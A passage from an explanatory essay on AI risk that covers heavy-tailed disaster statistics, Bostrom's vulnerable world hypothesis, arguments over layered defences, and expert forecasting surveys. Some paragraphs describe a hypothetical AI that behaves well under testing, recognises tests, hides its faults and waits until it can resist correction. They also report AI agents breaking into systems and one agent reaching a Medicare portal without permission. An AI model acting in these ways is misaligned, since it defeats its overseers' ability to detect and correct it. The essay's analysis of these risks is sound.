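Crawford concedes that under the traditional way of learning, people had to die before anyone introduced a fix. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands. During the twentieth century, societies increasingly demanded that products be tested before sale, and he sees the early testing of AI as part of that change. Language models get far more testing before release than the first cars did. But a drug company must convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while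 American AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready.

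## Could one rare disaster outweigh a falling trend?

American road deaths are a good measure of whether mitigations work because they come from tens of thousands of separate crashes. No single crash changes the annual total much, so a long fall in deaths is evidence that driving has become safer. A single war or epidemic, however, can do more damage than decades of ordinary ones, and the same may be true of some harms from AI.

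A rare disaster could outweigh a falling trend. People disagree about how likely such a disaster is, and a run of years without one is very weak evidence about that.

### What wars reveal about calm periods

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for most of the total. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) illustrates this with people's heights. Suppose Americans kept their average height of 1.7 metres but their heights were heavy-tailed. About 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people in random order would measure many tiny people in a row and underestimate the average until they reached a giant.

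Deaths in war follow this pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Among the larger ones, the chance that a conflict kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to

1 ÷ x^α

Statisticians call this a power law, and α is its tail exponent. A power law has a finite mean only if α is greater than 1. If α is exactly 1, conflicts ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of sizes (10,000 to 100,000 deaths, 100,000 to a million, and so on) adds the same amount to the mean. Because there are infinitely many ranges, the mean is infinite. If α is above 1, each range adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite.

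Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ, the inverse of α, at about 1.5, which puts α at about 0.67. At that value, conflicts ten times as deadly are only 4.6 times as rare, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds about twice as much to the expected number of deaths as the range below it. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, so taken literally, the estimate makes the expected number of deaths infinite. This is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. When Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at the world's population, they got a finite mean of 37 million deaths for conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population. That is about double the recorded average of 18 million, which is too low because the record doesn't include the worst wars that could happen.

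This matters for the "long peace", the near-absence of war between great powers since 1945, which the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average, and the gaps vary widely, so sixty years without one is no sign that they have become less likely. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a real change.

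Clauset reached a similar result with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, and found a 62% chance of a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The post-war pattern would have to last another 100 years before anyone could distinguish it from luck by the usual statistical standard. He rules out a dramatic change in the risk, but thinks a smaller one is possible.

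Whether violence appears to be falling also depends on the measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found that wars had not become more severe since 1816 despite strong population growth, which is an improvement relative to population but not in absolute terms. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by world population nearly always makes violence appear to decline, because the population has grown so much.

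Pinker had already answered an earlier paper of Taleb's. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he denies that he ever forecast an end to major wars, and argues that the evidence for the long peace goes beyond a count of wars. Conscription had declined, territorial conquest had almost vanished, and rich countries had stopped planning to fight each other. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened the point about conquest. But his general point still holds, because evidence about causes can show that a risk has changed long before the number of disasters does.

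Pinker also accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more damaging. He thinks it is then meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" overall. The same could be true of language models.

### A falling trend with rising expected harm

An example with invented numbers shows how far the visible trend and the expected harm can diverge. Suppose ordinary harm from AI starts at 100 units a year and falls by 20% a year. A disaster would cause 100,000 units of harm, and its chance is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year. The expected harm from the disaster each year is its chance that year times the harm it would cause.

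| Year | Ordinary harm | Chance of disaster | Expected harm from disaster | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.02% | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.04% | 40 | 104 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.08% | 80 | 131 |
| 5 | 41 | 0.16% | 160 | 201 |

By year five, ordinary harm has fallen by more than half, but total expected harm has almost doubled. There is a 99.7% chance that the disaster has not happened, in which case people have seen only steady improvement. If the pattern continued to year ten, expected harm would be about 5,100 units, and there would still be a 90% chance that people had seen only improvement.

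This result depends on the doubling and on the disaster's size. If the chance of disaster stayed at 0.01%, total expected harm would fall from 110 to 51 by year five. The chance would have to grow by about 62% a year for expected harm to be higher in year five than in year one. If the disaster caused 10,000 units of harm, the total would fall over those five years even with the doubling.

The example shows that incident counts and failure rates can't settle whether expected harm from AI is rising, because they would look the same whether the chance of disaster was doubling or shrinking. It doesn't show that expected harm is rising. The four years without a disaster since ChatGPT's launch are weak evidence too, because even if the chance of one had been 10% each year, there would have been a 66% chance of seeing none. Evidence about what models can do, how well their safeguards hold and how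 soon others can copy the models is more useful, since it bears on whether the chance of disaster is growing.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

People made cars and planes safer by learning from crashes, which works only if enough people survive each mistake to fix its cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that might not allow such learning. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put any ball back, because they "cannot un-invent" a technology.

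Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He describes the present arrangement as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features:

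- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed. His point is that nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

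Bostrom applies the argument to engineered pandemics. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably escape if it were a small nuclear bomb, but if it were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to cause a global disaster. The Aum Shinrikyo cult and Al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, so the motive is not purely hypothetical. He suggests that halving the number of people with such motives might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because so few are needed. In phishing, by contrast, halving the number of fraudsters would roughly halve the fraud.

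A disaster can happen without anyone intending it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the Trinity test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could correct that mistake before the next test, but nobody would have survived to correct the calculation about the atmosphere if it had been wrong.

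The same argument applies to loss of control over AI. An AI system might behave as its developers intend during testing, then pursue other aims once it has enough power that they can't stop it. Developers fix faults by noticing them and changing the model, which they couldn't do if the system hid its faults until it could resist being changed. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were different, because people could still investigate and retrain the models afterwards.

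The argument from irreversible error is strongest for loss of control, because people who had permanently lost control over AI could not try again. The survivors of even a terrible engineered pandemic could still screen DNA and prepare for the next one. But the evidence that loss of control is possible at all is weaker, since natural pandemics have killed millions of people and no AI system has ever taken control from humanity.

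Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Layers of defence and the cost of precaution

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to get past many protections before it could cause a catastrophe. Organisations don't let a new system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Financial controls, safety regulations and secure infrastructure would add further protection. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by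 examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems.

This is a good answer to the idea that one misunderstood instruction could end in disaster. It is weaker against a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, and newer models increasingly recognise tests. It also depends on people granting access gradually, but OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal without anyone deciding to let it in.

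Narayanan and Kapoor also object that precautions against a rare disaster can be dangerous. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose all of them. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. Concentrating control over AI also makes it easier for a government or company to abuse that control.

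Preventing such a disaster could require people to give up a great deal. Under Bostrom's general solution, a state might need to monitor everyone all the time to stop every small group from using an easy weapon of mass destruction. He imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and software checking the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges serious downsides but says almost nothing about them, because his aim is to work out what his hypothesis would imply. A government could use such a system to make itself impossible to remove, which would also be a disaster that nobody could correct.

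Many precautions are far less burdensome. Bostrom also proposes vetting the staff of some biology laboratories, having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, and developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. Narayanan and Kapoor support some precautions too, such as compulsory reporting of harmful events. The two sides disagree over measures that reduce one risk by increasing another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models to spread power and help defenders, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

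### Would smaller accidents come first?

Another reason for optimism is that smaller disasters might prompt governments to act before a very large one happens. Heavy tails partly support this, because smaller disasters are still more common than larger ones. If AI disasters had the same tail exponent as wars, about 100 would kill more than 1,000 people for every one that killed more than a million. The first to pass 1,000 deaths would have only about a 1% chance of passing a million.

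That calculation uses an exponent taken from wars and may not suit the disasters that worry people most. A pathogen that spreads easily could kill more than 1,000 people even if it were the first of its kind. An AI system that was waiting until it could resist correction would avoid causing smaller accidents before then. Warnings are probably most likely for failures in infrastructure, hospitals and transport, where a fault can harm a few people before it harms many.

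Governments also have to respond to the warnings, and they can sometimes do so quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But by early December, the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed that July had led to open letters and proposals, but no federal law.

### What forecasters expect

Several groups have estimated the chance of an AI disaster. The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with very good records at predicting world events) from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Respondents most often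 expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure.

The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
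| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. AI in late 2026 has not reached the rapid scenario, which includes physical as well as mental tasks, but it already does much more than assist.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations added no new mitigations. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths,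 more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts about a world with pragmatic mitigations. The number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. All 24 risks remained above 5%. The experts therefore expected mitigations to help a great deal, but not to make catastrophe unlikely.

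Those figures are hard to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigations. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but still striking. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were much less worried. Their answers imply roughly a 16% chance of a catastrophe by 2031, even though an event would have to kill only 50 people to count. Part of the gap may exist because Saeri and colleagues included intangible harms and used averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other survey used medians.

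The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts predicted that this risk would rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on tests of ability.

### How much weight can such estimates bear?

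Estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes differ far more than the surveys' medians suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together on the question. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

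Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify any of these numbers. A car insurer can estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so they can only guess.

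A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better. Someone could therefore exaggerate every remote risk a thousandfold without anybody noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting, which would push the estimates up.

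The objection is strong against anyone who treats 3% or 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is close to zero. Small probabilities still matter when the loss is enormous. A disaster that killed 10% of the world's population would kill about 800 million people. If its probability by 2030 is 0.08%, the experts' estimate for slow progress, that is around 640,000 expected deaths, more than 16 years of American road deaths at the 2024 rate. If the estimate is ten times too high, the expected toll is still 64,000 deaths.

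But multiplying a guess by a huge number can justify almost anything. Pinker makes this complaint about military planning, and blames worst-case thinking for the Iraq War and for weapons designed for every contingency. Money spent preventing one improbable catastrophe can't be spent on another, or on the ordinary harms that people can already see.

Some mitigations depend much less than others on the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe for their justification. Disease monitoring and better-protected hospitals are worth having even if that risk is negligible. A ban on open-weight models or constant surveillance of the public would do great harm if the risk were tiny, so anyone who proposes one needs much better evidence than a survey can provide.
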